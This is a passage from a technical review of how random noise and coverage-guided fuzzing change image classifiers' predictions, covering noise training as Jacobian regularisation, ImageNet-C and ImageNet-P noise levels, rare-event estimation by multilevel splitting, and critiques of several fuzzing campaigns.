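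Limiting each pixel's total change from the original image stops this growth. If no pixel may differ from its original value by more than 0.1, as with the optional cap in TensorFuzz, the standard deviation of the total noise on each pixel cannot exceed 0.1, however many steps the fuzzer takes. In the linear example, the flip probability after many steps then stays at or below about 0.6%, provided that the weights are spread over many pixels. With a limit of 0.2, it can reach about 11%. Clipping to the valid range also slows the growth, but a pixel can still change from black to white.

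A cap of 0.1 per pixel allows perturbations of length up to 5.5, and one of length 0.25 in the right direction would be enough to cause a failure. The fuzzer seldom finds that direction because its steps towards and away from the decision boundary largely cancel out.

Selection could prevent the cancelling. Suppose a fuzzer kept a mutated image only if its score gap was smaller than its parent's. With steps of σ = 0.05, each kept mutation would move the colour image about 0.04 closer to a flat boundary on average. The image would cross after about seven kept mutations, or roughly 14 tries, compared with 3.5 million tries using independent noisy copies. AFL is efficient on a program that checks its input bytes one at a time because it can build on this kind of partial success. TensorFuzz and DeepHunter instead keep images that raise coverage, and an image can activate a new neuron without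 moving closer to the boundary.

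## Controlled experiments: regularisation, noise and changed predictions

According to the flip formula, noise seldom changes a prediction if the image lies several noise standard deviations from the decision boundary. Only experiments can show whether training produces that distance. A developer can aim for it directly by training the network on noisy images, and a short calculation shows why this makes the network smoother.

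### Noise training as a penalty

Let y(x) be the list of a network's outputs for an image x, and let t be the target, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. The squared loss is ‖y(x) − t‖². During training, the developer adds independent noise ε with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out how this noise changes the loss when σ is small.

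The noise changes output k to approximately

yₖ(x + ε) ≈ yₖ(x) + Σᵢ Jₖᵢ εᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ Hₖᵢⱼ εᵢ εⱼ

Here Jₖᵢ is the rate at which output k changes with pixel i, and Hₖᵢⱼ is the matching second derivative. The full table of rates Jₖᵢ is the Jacobian, J. The next step is to subtract the target, square the result and average over the noise. Terms with a single ε average to zero, and so do products of the noise on two different pixels, while εᵢ² averages to σ². This leaves

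average noisy loss ≈ ‖y − t‖² + σ²‖J‖² + σ² Σₖ (yₖ − tₖ) Tₖ

where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries in the Jacobian, and Tₖ is the sum of the second derivatives Hₖᵢᵢ over the pixels.

The third term can be negative, so it isn't a proper penalty. Bishop showed that it drops out at the minimum. Without noise, the squared loss is lowest when each output equals the average target for its input. With noise, the best outputs differ from those averages by an amount proportional to σ². The third term multiplies that difference by another σ², so it is of order σ⁴ and negligible when σ is small. To first order in σ², then,

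noisy loss ≈ clean loss + σ²‖J‖²

Bishop writes a factor of ½ in front of both the loss and the penalty, which leaves their ratio unchanged. His result assumes a large training set and a network flexible enough to fit the average targets. He shows that the two losses have the same minimum, but not that they agree at every step of training.

The penalty shrinks the gradient of the gap between the correct output and a rival, while the clean loss keeps the gap itself near 1 when the targets are 1 and 0. This increases the distance to the decision boundary. The penalty weights the squared Jacobian norm by the square of the noise level σ, so the weight is 0.01 at σ = 0.1 but only 0.0004 at σ = 0.02.

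Most classifiers train with a different loss, cross-entropy, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Bishop's penalty then divides each squared derivative by y(1 − y), where y is the output probability. If y is the logistic function of a score a, the penalty is proportional to y(1 − y)‖∇a‖². The weight y(1 − y) is 0.25 at the decision boundary, where y = 0.5, and about 0.01 at y = 0.99. Training with noise therefore flattens the scores mainly around images near a boundary, where most flips occur.

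Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, describe the effect as smoothing the target. The network essentially learns the correct answer averaged over the noise. If the correct answer jumps from 0 to 1 at some pixel value, its average climbs gradually over a few σ. They also note the drawback that training has to present many more samples to average over the noise.

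### Jacobian regularisation

A developer can instead add the Jacobian penalty to the loss without adding noise. Bishop argued in *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (1995) that explicit regularisation should be the method of choice for most practical applications. For image classifiers, the difficulty was the amount of computation, because calculating ‖J‖² exactly takes one backward pass through the network for each class, or 1,000 passes for ImageNet.

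In *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) replaced those passes with a random estimate. Their method picks a random direction v of length 1 in the space of class scores, calculates the gradient of the weighted score v·z with respect to the pixels, squares its length and multiplies by the number of classes. The average of this estimate over all directions is exactly ‖J‖². For ten classes, the standard deviation of a single estimate can be as large as 122% of the true value, but over a batch of 100 similar images it falls to about 12%. Training with one direction per image produced almost the same network as training with the exact calculation. It took about 1.3 times as long as usual for a small network on MNIST and at most about twice as long in their other tests.

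They then trained the same network with different regularisers. Their MNIST network was a version of LeNet, and their CIFAR-10 network was a somewhat larger convolutional network. Dropout, one of the methods they compared, switches off a random half of the neurons in some layers at each training step. The table gives averages over five runs on the full training sets:

| Regulariser | MNIST accuracy | MNIST Jacobian norm | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 Jacobian norm |
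|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |
| All three | 99.1% | 1.2 | 78.6% | 5.2 |

On both datasets, the Jacobian penalty reduced the norm by a factor of about 30. A network can also lower the norm by shrinking all its scores, without moving the boundaries, so Hoffman and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the test images and measured accuracy. On MNIST, the network with the Jacobian penalty withstood the noise best, and the penalty also helped on CIFAR-10. They found that the penalty could typically double the length of the perturbation needed to fool a network without much loss of clean accuracy. This gain is substantial, but smaller than you might expect from the fall in the norm.

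On ImageNet, however, the penalty improved resistance to adversarial perturbations but made no visible difference to accuracy under white noise. Hoffman and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, only once at each of three penalty strengths and once without the penalty, using weight decay and random cropping in all four runs. They suggest that the network was already robust to white noise, but leave the question for further study.

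Lowering the Jacobian norm also did little to improve accuracy on digits from another source. On the USPS digits, the MNIST network scored 80.4% without regularisation, 81.3% with the Jacobian penalty and 83.3% with weight decay. The first two figures are within each other's margin of error.

### What each regulariser has been shown to do

Weight decay clearly lowered sensitivity in the experiments above, cutting the Jacobian norm sevenfold on MNIST and fourfold on CIFAR-10, with slightly better accuracy. Its effect on flips is less certain. Hoffman and colleagues drew random two-dimensional slices through the regions that the MNIST network assigned to each class. Weight decay smoothed the ragged edges of these regions but did not necessarily make the regions larger. They published the noise results as curves, and in ranking the methods they said only that the Jacobian penalty came first.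 They do not state that weight decay alone lowers the flip rate, though this is a reasonable inference from the lower norm.

For dropout, even the inference is doubtful, because it lowered the Jacobian norm by a third on MNIST but raised it by 60% on CIFAR-10, where it also gave the best clean accuracy of any single method. Larger score gaps may have offset the steeper gradients, but the norm and the accuracy aren't enough to tell. A developer who uses dropout to prevent overfitting can't assume that it also makes the network robust to noise.

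Keeping a network small also limits its complexity, but the evidence for doing so is unfavourable. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) found that a compact network with many of its connections removed made fewer errors on both clean and corrupted images than a version with even more removed. Larger networks generally did better. As a percentage of an older network's flip rate, the average across ten kinds of small image change was 58.0% for a ResNet-50 and 43.2% for the much larger ResNeXt-101.

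The effect of data augmentation depends on how the images are altered. Random cropping and mirroring are part of ordinary ImageNet training, but neither adds pixel noise, so their effect on noise flips can only be presumed unless someone trains the same network with and without them. There is better evidence for more varied augmentation. When Hendrycks and Dietterich added copies of the training images in the style of paintings, the mean corruption error of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 69.3%. This score is the network's error rate over 15 kinds of corruption as a percentage of the error rate of AlexNet, a 2012 network. A copy of the benchmark's leaderboard on ecosyste.ms lists 53.6% for the same architecture trained with two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix. That network's error on clean images was 24.2%, almost the same as the ordinary network's 23.9%, so better accuracy on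 clean images does not explain the gain. However, only three of the 15 corruptions are noise, and the score measures errors, not flips.

*Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) reports significantly lower corruption errors and flip rates. The method combines self-training with RandAugment, a set of random image alterations, so the improvement can't be credited to one regulariser.

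Noise training has the most direct support, provided that the noise is strong enough. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) trained a pretrained ResNet-50 further, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch. This did better on corrupted images than almost all earlier defences, and the noise level was crucial to the result. They improved on it with adversarial noise training, in which a second, small network learns to produce the pixel noise that causes the classifier the most errors. The classifier trains on that noise, on noise from earlier stages of the second network and on clean images. A variant whose noise is correlated over small patches has a mean corruption error of 63% on the leaderboard, with the same clean error as the ordinary ResNet-50. Rusak and colleagues found equivalent gains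 on corruptions other than noise, but accuracy under adversarial attack improved only slightly.

Weak noise can leave a network almost unchanged. Hendrycks and Dietterich fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for five epochs so that its predictions on noisy images would match its predictions on the clean originals. They drew the noise uniformly from ranges of up to ±0.1, the widest of which has a standard deviation of about 15 brightness levels out of 255. No setting improved the mean corruption error, or even the results on noise. The best version's average flip rate was 57% of AlexNet's, compared with 58% before fine-tuning. The penalty in Bishop's formula grows with σ², so noise this weak may have added too little penalty.

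A related method lowered flips much more by using adversarial perturbations instead of random noise. It trains a network to give similar class scores to an image and its adversarial copy. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that it cut the average flip probability of a ResNet-50 by 41% on a smaller version of ImageNet, even though other researchers had already shown that attacks could defeat it.

### Noise levels in ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P

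Hendrycks and Dietterich built two benchmarks from the ImageNet validation images. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions, including Gaussian noise, at five levels of severity. ImageNet-P applies much smaller perturbations and measures how often the prediction changes. Networks must not be trained on the benchmarks' corruptions, so the results reflect ordinary training.

The code library yamle, which adapts the benchmark's original code, lists the noise level at each severity. In the table, the last column gives the number of successive mutations after which a fuzzer's accumulated noise would reach the ImageNet-C level, if each mutation added noise with σ = 0.05 (13 brightness levels) and clipping had no effect:

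| Severity | σ for ImageNet-C | In brightness levels | σ for 32 by 32 images | In brightness levels | Mutations to reach the ImageNet-C level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 20 | 0.04 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 31 | 0.06 | 15 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 46 | 0.08 | 20 | 13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 66 | 0.09 | 23 | 27 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 97 | 0.10 | 26 | 58 |

A fuzzer that limits the change in each pixel to 0.1 cannot go beyond the range between severities 1 and 2, however long it runs. Clipping also reduces the noise at the highest severity. Without clipping, noise with σ = 0.38 on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would have a length of about 147. *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (2023) gives the average length in ImageNet-C as 99.3, which corresponds to an effective σ of about 0.26.

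Hendrycks and Dietterich report each network's Gaussian-noise error as an average over the five severities, relative to AlexNet's. Multiplying by AlexNet's error of 88.6% gives the absolute rates below. These rates also give a lower limit on how many predictions changed. If noise raises a network's error rate from 24% to 71%, at least 47% of its predictions must have changed from right to wrong.

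| Network | Error on clean images | Average error under ImageNet-C noise | Predictions changed by ImageNet-C noise | Predictions changed by ImageNet-P noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44% | 89% | at least 45% | 24% |
| VGG-19 | 28% | 79% | at least 51% | 18% |
| ResNet-18 | 30% | 77% | at least 47% | 18% |
| ResNet-50 | 24% | 71% | at least 47% | 14% |

These results contradict any general claim that modern networks are unaffected by random noise. All four networks lost at least 45 percentage points of accuracy on average. The loss was about as large for ResNet-50 as for AlexNet, so ResNet-50's lower error under noise came from its better accuracy on clean images. The ResNet-18 result also limits the explanation that Hoffman and colleagues gave for their ImageNet experiment, because a standard ResNet-18 may be robust to weak noise but is not robust to noise at ImageNet-C levels.

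Rusak and colleagues cite two comparisons in which networks' accuracy fell much faster than human viewers' as the distortion grew. This suggests that networks fail on some noisy images that people can still label. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that alter a network's internal representation of an image, leaves out severity 5, the highest level, because the corruption often hides the object. A changed prediction at that level may therefore not be an error by the network. This explanation is less plausible for severities 1 to 4.

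The ImageNet-P flip rates are for weaker noise, which Hendrycks and Dietterich call minute. They compared each noisy image with its clean original, so their figure is a flip rate in the sense used here, but it covers all images, including those the network already misclassifies. A fuzzer starts only from correctly classified images, which tend to lie further from a decision boundary, so it would probably find fewer flips. The paper gives no σ for this noise, so a tester cannot compare the 14% for ResNet-50 with a fuzzing result at a known noise level.

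A network can still lose accuracy on noisy images after training on some. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) describes a ResNet-18 trained with noise in a tenth of the training images and tested with noise in half of the test images. The paper gives the noise variance as 0.26, but in the benchmark's code 0.26 is the standard deviation at severity 4. The network labelled 43.0% of the noisy test images and 48.9% of the whole test set correctly, which implies about 55% for the clean images. The experiment did not include a network trained without noise, so it doesn't show how much the noisy training images helped.

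### Where flips are rare

The most recent of these measurements comes from SwordBench, which tested CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on images paired with their captions. Gaussian noise visibly lowered CLIP's accuracy starting at severity 3, or 46 brightness levels. Shot noise, which imitates the random arrival of light at a sensor, did so starting at severity 4. The drop at severity 4 also appeared in the other networks tested. CLIP thus seems to tolerate noise of 20 to 31 brightness levels fairly well, at least on the concepts in that benchmark. But OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, so how well the newest vision models tolerate noise remains an open question.

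How much noise a network can tolerate depends heavily on the kind of image. In Ford and colleagues' experiment, noise with σ = 0.3, or about 77 brightness levels, changed at most 3.1% of the ordinary digit classifier's predictions from right to wrong. A digit is a bright stroke on a dark background, so it stays legible under noise that would hide the differences between two breeds of dog.

For photographs in 1,000 classes and networks with ordinary training, the evidence does not support the claim that noise of 20 brightness levels or more "rarely flips" a prediction. ResNet-50 changed 14% of its predictions under the weaker noise of ImageNet-P, and the rate at 20 levels should be at least as high. Below 20 levels, the claim can hold for many individual images without holding for the test set as a whole. Assuming a flat boundary, an image keeps its label in at least 99% of noisy copies if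 σ is less than about 0.43 times its boundary distance. For the colour image with a boundary distance of 0.25, this limit is 27 brightness levels, and a fuzzer that adds noise of 13 levels per mutation would exceed it on the fifth mutation. For an image with a boundary distance of 0.05, the limit is 5 levels, which the first mutation would exceed.

Training with strong noise can raise these limits, and the Jacobian penalty has raised them for small images. A fuzzing report therefore needs to state whether the network was trained on similar noise and how much total noise the images contained when the predictions changed.

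### Estimating flip probabilities that sampling cannot reach

When noise is well within the safe range, a tester may run a million noisy copies and see no flip. The true probability could then be one in ten million or zero, and further sampling is a slow way to find out. Estimating a flip probability of 3 in 10 million with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 350 million copies.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of fairly common ones. The tester needs a score for how close a noisy copy is to a flip. For a classifier, this can be the original class's lead over its nearest rival, which reaches zero when the prediction flips.

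The method starts with a large number of noisy copies of one image. It keeps the 10% with the smallest leads and duplicates them until it has the original number again. It then makes a long series of small random changes to the noise in each copy so that the duplicates differ. It accepts a change only if the lead stays below the cutoff for that 10%, and it adjusts the acceptance rule so that the copies still follow the original noise distribution. The result is a fresh sample of the noise that brings the image at least this close to a flip. The method repeats the selection on this sample until at least 10% of the copies have flipped. The flip probability is the product of the fractions that survived each round.

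The digit from the earlier example, with a lead of 2.1 and a boundary distance of 0.25, shows how the estimate builds up. At σ = 0.05 and with a flat boundary, the rounds would go as follows:

| Round | Upper limit on the lead | Share of copies that survive | Running estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 10% | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
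| 5 | 0.31 | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 10% | 1 in a million |
| 7 | 0 (a flip) | 29% | 3 in 10 million |

With 10,000 copies and 1,000 small changes per copy between rounds, this takes about 60 million runs of the network. The advantage of splitting over plain sampling grows as flips become rarer. If the boundary distance were 0.5, the flip probability would be about 10⁻²³, and splitting would need roughly 230 million runs, compared with about 10²⁵ for plain sampling.

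Splitting keeps partial successes, as AFL does with a file header, and measures them by the lead itself, so it needs access to the class scores. It can fail if wrong predictions lie in small pockets that can't be predicted from the surrounding scores, because there are then no useful differences in the lead to select on.

If no flip is possible, the rounds would never end, so Webb and colleagues set a minimum probability and report zero once the running estimate falls below it. A zero therefore means "below the chosen minimum" and does not prove that no failing input exists. Webb and colleagues warn that a tester who fears a deliberate attacker should care more about the nearest failure than about how common failures are.

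The splitting method was tested on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. The network's developers had specified 500 properties, and formal verification had shown that 172 could be violated. Plain sampling with 10 billion inputs missed eight of the 172. Splitting found violations of all 172 and correctly reported none for the other 328. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling.

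Webb and colleagues also tested the method on ten test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with noise drawn uniformly within a fixed range for every pixel. Its estimates closely matched those from plain sampling where flips were common enough for plain sampling to count. The same held for a network with about two million weights on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The method needed more of the small random changes between rounds for the larger CIFAR images than for the MNIST digits, and its estimates were less accurate with too few.

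With this tool they could track flip probabilities during training, even when these were far too small to estimate by sampling. They first trained an MNIST network normally, then trained it further with a method that limits the worst loss within ±0.1 of each pixel value. At several stages they estimated the flip probability for 50 test images under uniform noise, treating anything below about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ as zero. Under noise of up to ±0.1, or 26 brightness levels, the normally trained network was already robust on most of the images. The extra training lowered the flip probability at ±0.2, twice the range it was designed for. At ±0.3, or 77 levels, the network became less robust again after about 20 epochs of the extra training, so testing only at ±0.1 and ±0.2 would have missed this decline.

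## Fuzzing campaigns: what was found, and by which mutations

The controlled experiments added noise of a known strength to an image and counted the changed predictions. Fuzzing campaigns are harder to interpret because mutations accumulate, the fuzzer selects which mutated images to keep, and most fuzzers mix noise with blur, rotation or other changes. A campaign can therefore produce thousands of failures without showing whether noise caused any of them.

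### Numerical errors

The image experiments that Odena and Goodfellow ran with TensorFuzz give the best evidence of what guided noise can find, because noise was the only mutation they used. In the first experiment, they trained a network on MNIST digits to 98% accuracy and deliberately used an unsafe calculation of the cross-entropy loss. No MNIST image triggered a "not a number" value, but TensorFuzz found a noisy image that did in each of ten runs. Ten runs of random search, with 100,000 samples each, found none. If the samples were independent, the error rate under random search was below about 3 in a million, with 95% confidence.

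These errors may have had little to do with the decision boundary. Odena and Goodfellow do not describe the fault in detail, but in a common one, the network turns its scores into probabilities by taking exponentials, and the loss then multiplies the logarithm of each probability by its target. If a class's score is more than about 104 below the highest score, its probability is too small for a 32-bit number and becomes zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and multiplying that by a target of zero gives "not a number". The network is extremely confident about any image that triggers this fault, so the image is probably far from any boundary.

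Coverage guidance is well suited to finding such an image. Once TensorFuzz has stored activations across the ordinary range, images that still count as new tend to have more extreme activations, and later mutations start from those images. Odena and Goodfellow argue that a gradient-based search would be difficult here because there is no obvious measure of how close an output is to "not a number". But a tester who knew about the fault described above could follow the gradient of the leading score.

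The fuzzer may have outperformed random search because it tested stronger noise, rather than because it used coverage. Odena and Goodfellow do not say whether their random search added noise only once to each original image. If it did, that noise was much weaker than what had accumulated in the fuzzer's queue. A comparison with a fuzzer that kept mutated images at random, regardless of coverage, would distinguish the two explanations.

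### A network and its lower-precision copy

Developers often store a network's weights and activations with fewer bits to make it smaller and faster, a step called quantisation. Odena and Goodfellow trained another MNIST classifier with 32-bit numbers, then cut every weight and activation to 16 bits. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. The fuzzer then added noise, changing no pixel by more than 0.4 in total, and found a disagreement for 70% of the images they tried. Their plot shows ten runs, so this probably means seven images out of ten, and the true share could be from about 35% to 93%. Random search with the same number of mutations found no disagreements.

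If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the cap allows a pixel to change by up to 0.4, or 102 brightness levels on a 0–255 scale. A digit should still be legible, because a black background pixel can rise no higher than 0.4 and a white stroke pixel can fall no lower than 0.6.

This experiment does concern the decision boundary, because two nearly identical networks can disagree only on an image whose two highest scores are nearly equal. For the digit classifier from the theory section, the gradient of the score gap has norm 8.4, so if rounding shifts the gap by 0.01, the two versions disagree only in a strip about 0.0012 wide along the boundary. If an image lies exactly on the boundary, a mutation with σ = 0.05 moves it into that strip about 1% of the time and to the far side of the boundary about half the time. Noise therefore probably changed the 32-bit network's prediction many times for every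 disagreement the fuzzer recorded.

This campaign gives the most direct evidence of any that noise can reach a boundary. Uniform noise over ±0.4 has a standard deviation of 0.23, which is weaker than the noise that seldom fooled an ordinary digit classifier in Ford and colleagues' experiment. Yet the fuzzer brought most of its images to a boundary, apparently because it tried repeatedly and selected among the results, whereas adding noise once rarely works. But the result comes from a handful of images and one digit classifier, so it may not apply to photographs.

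Odena and Goodfellow also fuzzed a language model trained to write Shakespearean text one character at a time. Each mutation deleted, inserted or replaced one character in the text the model had to continue. They ran the fuzzer and random search for 24 hours each. Both methods made the model repeat words, but the fuzzer made it write six of ten forbidden words, while random search produced only one. This supports coverage guidance, but they ran each method only once, so the difference could be partly luck. The result has no bearing on pixel noise, because replacing a character is a discrete change, not a small change in a continuous value.

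### Failures from DeepHunter's eight transformations

Xie and colleagues started their 24-hour DeepHunter campaigns with 1,000 correctly classified images for each MNIST and CIFAR-10 network and 500 for each ImageNet network. The table gives the number of distinct failing images, in thousands, for three of the six coverage criteria:

| Network | Dataset | Neuron coverage | k-multisection coverage | Boundary coverage |
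|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | MNIST | 6.9 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| LeNet-4 | MNIST | 4.7 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| LeNet-5 | MNIST | 2.9 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 2.2 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| MobileNet | ImageNet | 1.5 | 10.8 | 11.6 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 1.3 | 8.1 | 8.8 |

In 2018, Xie and colleagues sorted the failures by network and by coverage criterion but not by transformation, so noise, one of the eight transformations, may have caused most of them or none. They also didn't run an unguided fuzzer, so we can't tell how many failures the same transformations would have produced without coverage guidance.

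The zero for ResNet-20 under neuron coverage is more informative than the large counts. Once neuron coverage stalled, the queue stopped growing, so every later mutation was a single step from an image already in it. Xie and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to make this network fail with one transformation within DeepHunter's limits. Under the other five criteria the queue kept growing, so changes could build up, and the same network failed on 6,100 to 7,900 images. The theory predicts the same pattern for noise, where one step seldom reaches the boundary but a long chain may. The result also suggests that a coverage measure can help a fuzzer simply by letting it build on its own mutated images.

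In another experiment, they measured a failure rate instead of a count. For each MNIST and CIFAR-10 network, they saved two earlier versions from partway through training and chose seeds that all three versions classified correctly. They then tested the earlier versions on the mutated images that the finished network still classified correctly. With images from k-multisection fuzzing, the earliest ResNet-20 misclassified 18.3% and the middle one 12.8%. So fuzzing can distinguish networks that perform identically on the seeds. But the comparison favours the finished network because its own failures were left out, and the rates again cover all eight transformations together.

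### Gradient steps and noise in one campaign

Zhang and Sui (2026), in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, built a fuzzer that mutates and tests many images at once. They ran it on three traffic-sign networks with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, two CIFAR-100 networks and one network for TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Each seed image came with a lower and an upper limit for every pixel, and the fuzzer forced every mutated image back within them. A violation is a mutated image within these limits that the network misclassifies.

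For each batch, the fuzzer picks one of three mutations. It takes a gradient step with probability 0.5 and adds Gaussian noise with probability 0.3. With probability 0.2 it moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down at random. This last mutation is also random noise, because it does not depend on the network, although Zhang and Sui describe it as pushing images towards the edge of the permitted region.

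Gradient steps are far more powerful than Gaussian noise. For a step size of η, the noise has a standard deviation of η/2 on each pixel value. In a linear classifier whose weights all have the same size, moving every pixel value by η against the gradient changes the score gap by 2√d times the standard deviation of the change caused by noise, where d is the number of pixel values. For a 30-by-30-pixel colour image of a traffic sign, this factor is about 104. Gradient steps therefore probably found most of the first violations.

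On the traffic-sign networks, the best batched version recorded 75,208 violations, compared with 19,229 for a version that processes one image at a time. The figures were 61,527 and 14,562 on CIFAR-100, and 25,274 and 16,890 on TinyImageNet. Zhang and Sui do not break these results down by mutation.

Even such a breakdown could mislead, because the fuzzer returns violating images to its queue and gives each a selection weight of at least 100, compared with 10 for an image that only raises coverage. If the queue holds one violating image and nine that only raised coverage, the fuzzer picks the violating image at least 53% of the time. Suppose a gradient step has moved that image 0.25 past a flat boundary. Noise with σ = 0.05 would move it back across the boundary only 3 times in 10 million, so nearly every noisy copy would count as a new violation, even though the gradient step caused it.

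The totals are consistent with this. On the traffic signs, the batched fuzzer generated 417.9 mutated images per second. If it ran for the full 60 seconds on each of the three networks, it generated about 75,200 images, and practically all of them were violations. The same calculation gives a violation rate of about 98% for the other two datasets, so the totals mainly measure how fast the fuzzer generates images.

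On traffic signs, the batched version found about four times as many violations as the one-at-a-time version. Zhang and Sui credit its throughput, which was about five times as high. Neuron coverage doesn't explain the difference, because every version reached 100% coverage on that dataset. But speed can't fully explain how early the violations appeared. The batched version recorded its first violation after 0.06 seconds, or about 25 images. The one-at-a-time version recorded none in its first 60 seconds, when it should have tested about 4,800 images. On all three datasets, its first violation appeared just after the 60-second time limit for a single seed. Perhaps the tool logged results only when each run ended, or its fixed step size worked much less well.

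### Fog, blur and contrast

The largest campaign is the FuzzInsight study by Vekariya and colleagues. They combined seven coverage criteria, three rules for selecting seeds and four datasets into 84 configurations, and ran each for up to 15,000 iterations. The mutations included fog, rain, blur, and changes in brightness and contrast, with no strict limit on how far a pixel could change. One contrast change made a network read a clearly legible 6 as a 5. In total the study collected 1,539,109 misclassified images. In the table, SVHN is a set of house numbers from Google Street View, and the last two columns give accuracy on the failing images, averaged over the coverage criteria:

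| Dataset | Accuracy on original test set | Seeds | Failing images | Failing images per seed | Accuracy on failing images before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.0% | 9,860 | 163,327 | 17 | 2.7% | 89.4% |
| SVHN | 92.8% | 24,166 | 261,509 | 11 | 7.1% | 68.6% |
| GTSRB | 99.7% | 12,593 | 190,984 | 15 | 1.1% | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.0% | 7,400 | 923,289 | 125 | 0.4% | 85.4% |

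The near-zero accuracy before retraining follows from how the fuzzer selected the images. It saved a mutated image as a failure only if the network misclassified it, so accuracy on the saved images should be zero however good the network is. If a fuzzer makes a million mutated images and the network misclassifies 1% of them, the network's accuracy is 99% on all of them but 0% on the 10,000 saved as failures. The few correct answers in the table may come from small differences between fuzzing and the later evaluation, such as rounding in the saved images.

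Vekariya and colleagues take the low accuracy as a sign that the networks critically need hardening. Supporting that conclusion requires a failure rate, which depends on how many mutated images the networks classified correctly as well as how many they misclassified.

Vekariya and colleagues retrained each network on failures found with one coverage criterion and tested it on failures found with others. The gains averaged 77.5 percentage points. The training and test failures all came from the same pool of seeds and the same kinds of mutation, so a retrained network may already have seen a test image's house number in slightly thinner fog. The gains show that networks can learn to handle these mutations, but not how they would cope with different ones.

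Accuracy on the original test images fell by only 0.37 points on average after retraining. However, the seeds came from that test set, so the networks were tested on many images whose altered copies they had retrained on. This overlap can't explain the most favourable result, a rise of more than 3.6 points on CIFAR-100, because the network already classified those seeds correctly before retraining, so the rise must have come from other images.

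The study also aimed to cover sensor noise, but Vekariya and colleagues do not count failures by mutation. Noise could account for a small share of the failures, because fog and brightness changes shift many pixels in the same direction and so don't average out over the image as independent noise does.

### How much coverage guidance contributed

The choice of coverage criterion made little difference in the FuzzInsight study. One of the seven criteria, latent space class dispersion, measures how far an image's activations lie from the average for its class. On CIFAR-100, fuzzing guided by this criterion reached 79.8% k-multisection coverage, while fuzzing guided by k-multisection coverage reached 75.8%. The gains from retraining were also nearly equal. The seven criteria may guide the search about equally well, or the mutations may account for most of the results and guidance may add little.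 An unguided fuzzer with the same mutations could have distinguished between these explanations, but none of the 84 configurations was unguided.

The rule for selecting seeds mattered more. Vekariya and colleagues proposed Equalized Sampling, which skips a seed once the fuzzer has mutated it and its descendants 100 times. On CIFAR-100, retraining on the failures found with this rule raised accuracy on failing images by 84 points. The gain was 77 points with DeepHunter's rule and only 24 with TensorFuzz's, which drew its failures from about a tenth of the seeds. Retraining on that narrow set also lowered accuracy on the original test images by 43 points.

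A coverage measure might help more if it rewarded progress towards the decision boundary. *Robust Black-box Testing of Deep Neural Networks using Co-Domain Coverage* (Gupta, Saha and Rai, 2024) comes close to this with a measure based only on the network's output. Its fuzzer, CoDoFuzz, uses a grid with a row for each class and a column for each range of confidence. A picture of a ship that the network labels "truck" with a probability of 0.689 goes into the "truck" row, in the column for 0.6 to 0.7. The fuzzer keeps a mutated image only if the image's cell still has room.

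Most correctly classified images have high confidence, so they fill the high-confidence cells early. The fuzzer then favours mutated images on which confidence has fallen, which tend to lie nearer a decision boundary. Gupta and colleagues report that, across six datasets, CoDoFuzz found more misclassified images and more distinct errors than fuzzing with any other coverage measure they tested. They list colour, contrast, blur, cropping, scaling, flipping and rotation as examples of its mutations, but do not mention noise.

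An earlier tool, *DeepSmartFuzzer*, replaced random mutation with a search. Demir, Eniser and Sen (2019) argue that random mutation limits both TensorFuzz and DeepHunter. Their fuzzer changes the brightness, contrast or blur of one region of an image at a time. It tries sequences of these changes and, using a method developed for game-playing programs, spends more effort on those that have increased coverage, rather than those that have come closer to causing a failure. They report higher coverage than earlier fuzzers achieved, but this makes the tool better at finding faults only if coverage correlates with failures.

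### Failing images and faults

The number of failing images can far exceed the number of faults, because many similar images can fail for the same reason. A small colour image with 3,072 values can be turned into about 6,000 new images by changing a single value one brightness level up or down. If the original image fails and lies well past a decision boundary, nearly all of the new images fail too. A fuzzer that removes only exact duplicates would count each of these failures separately.

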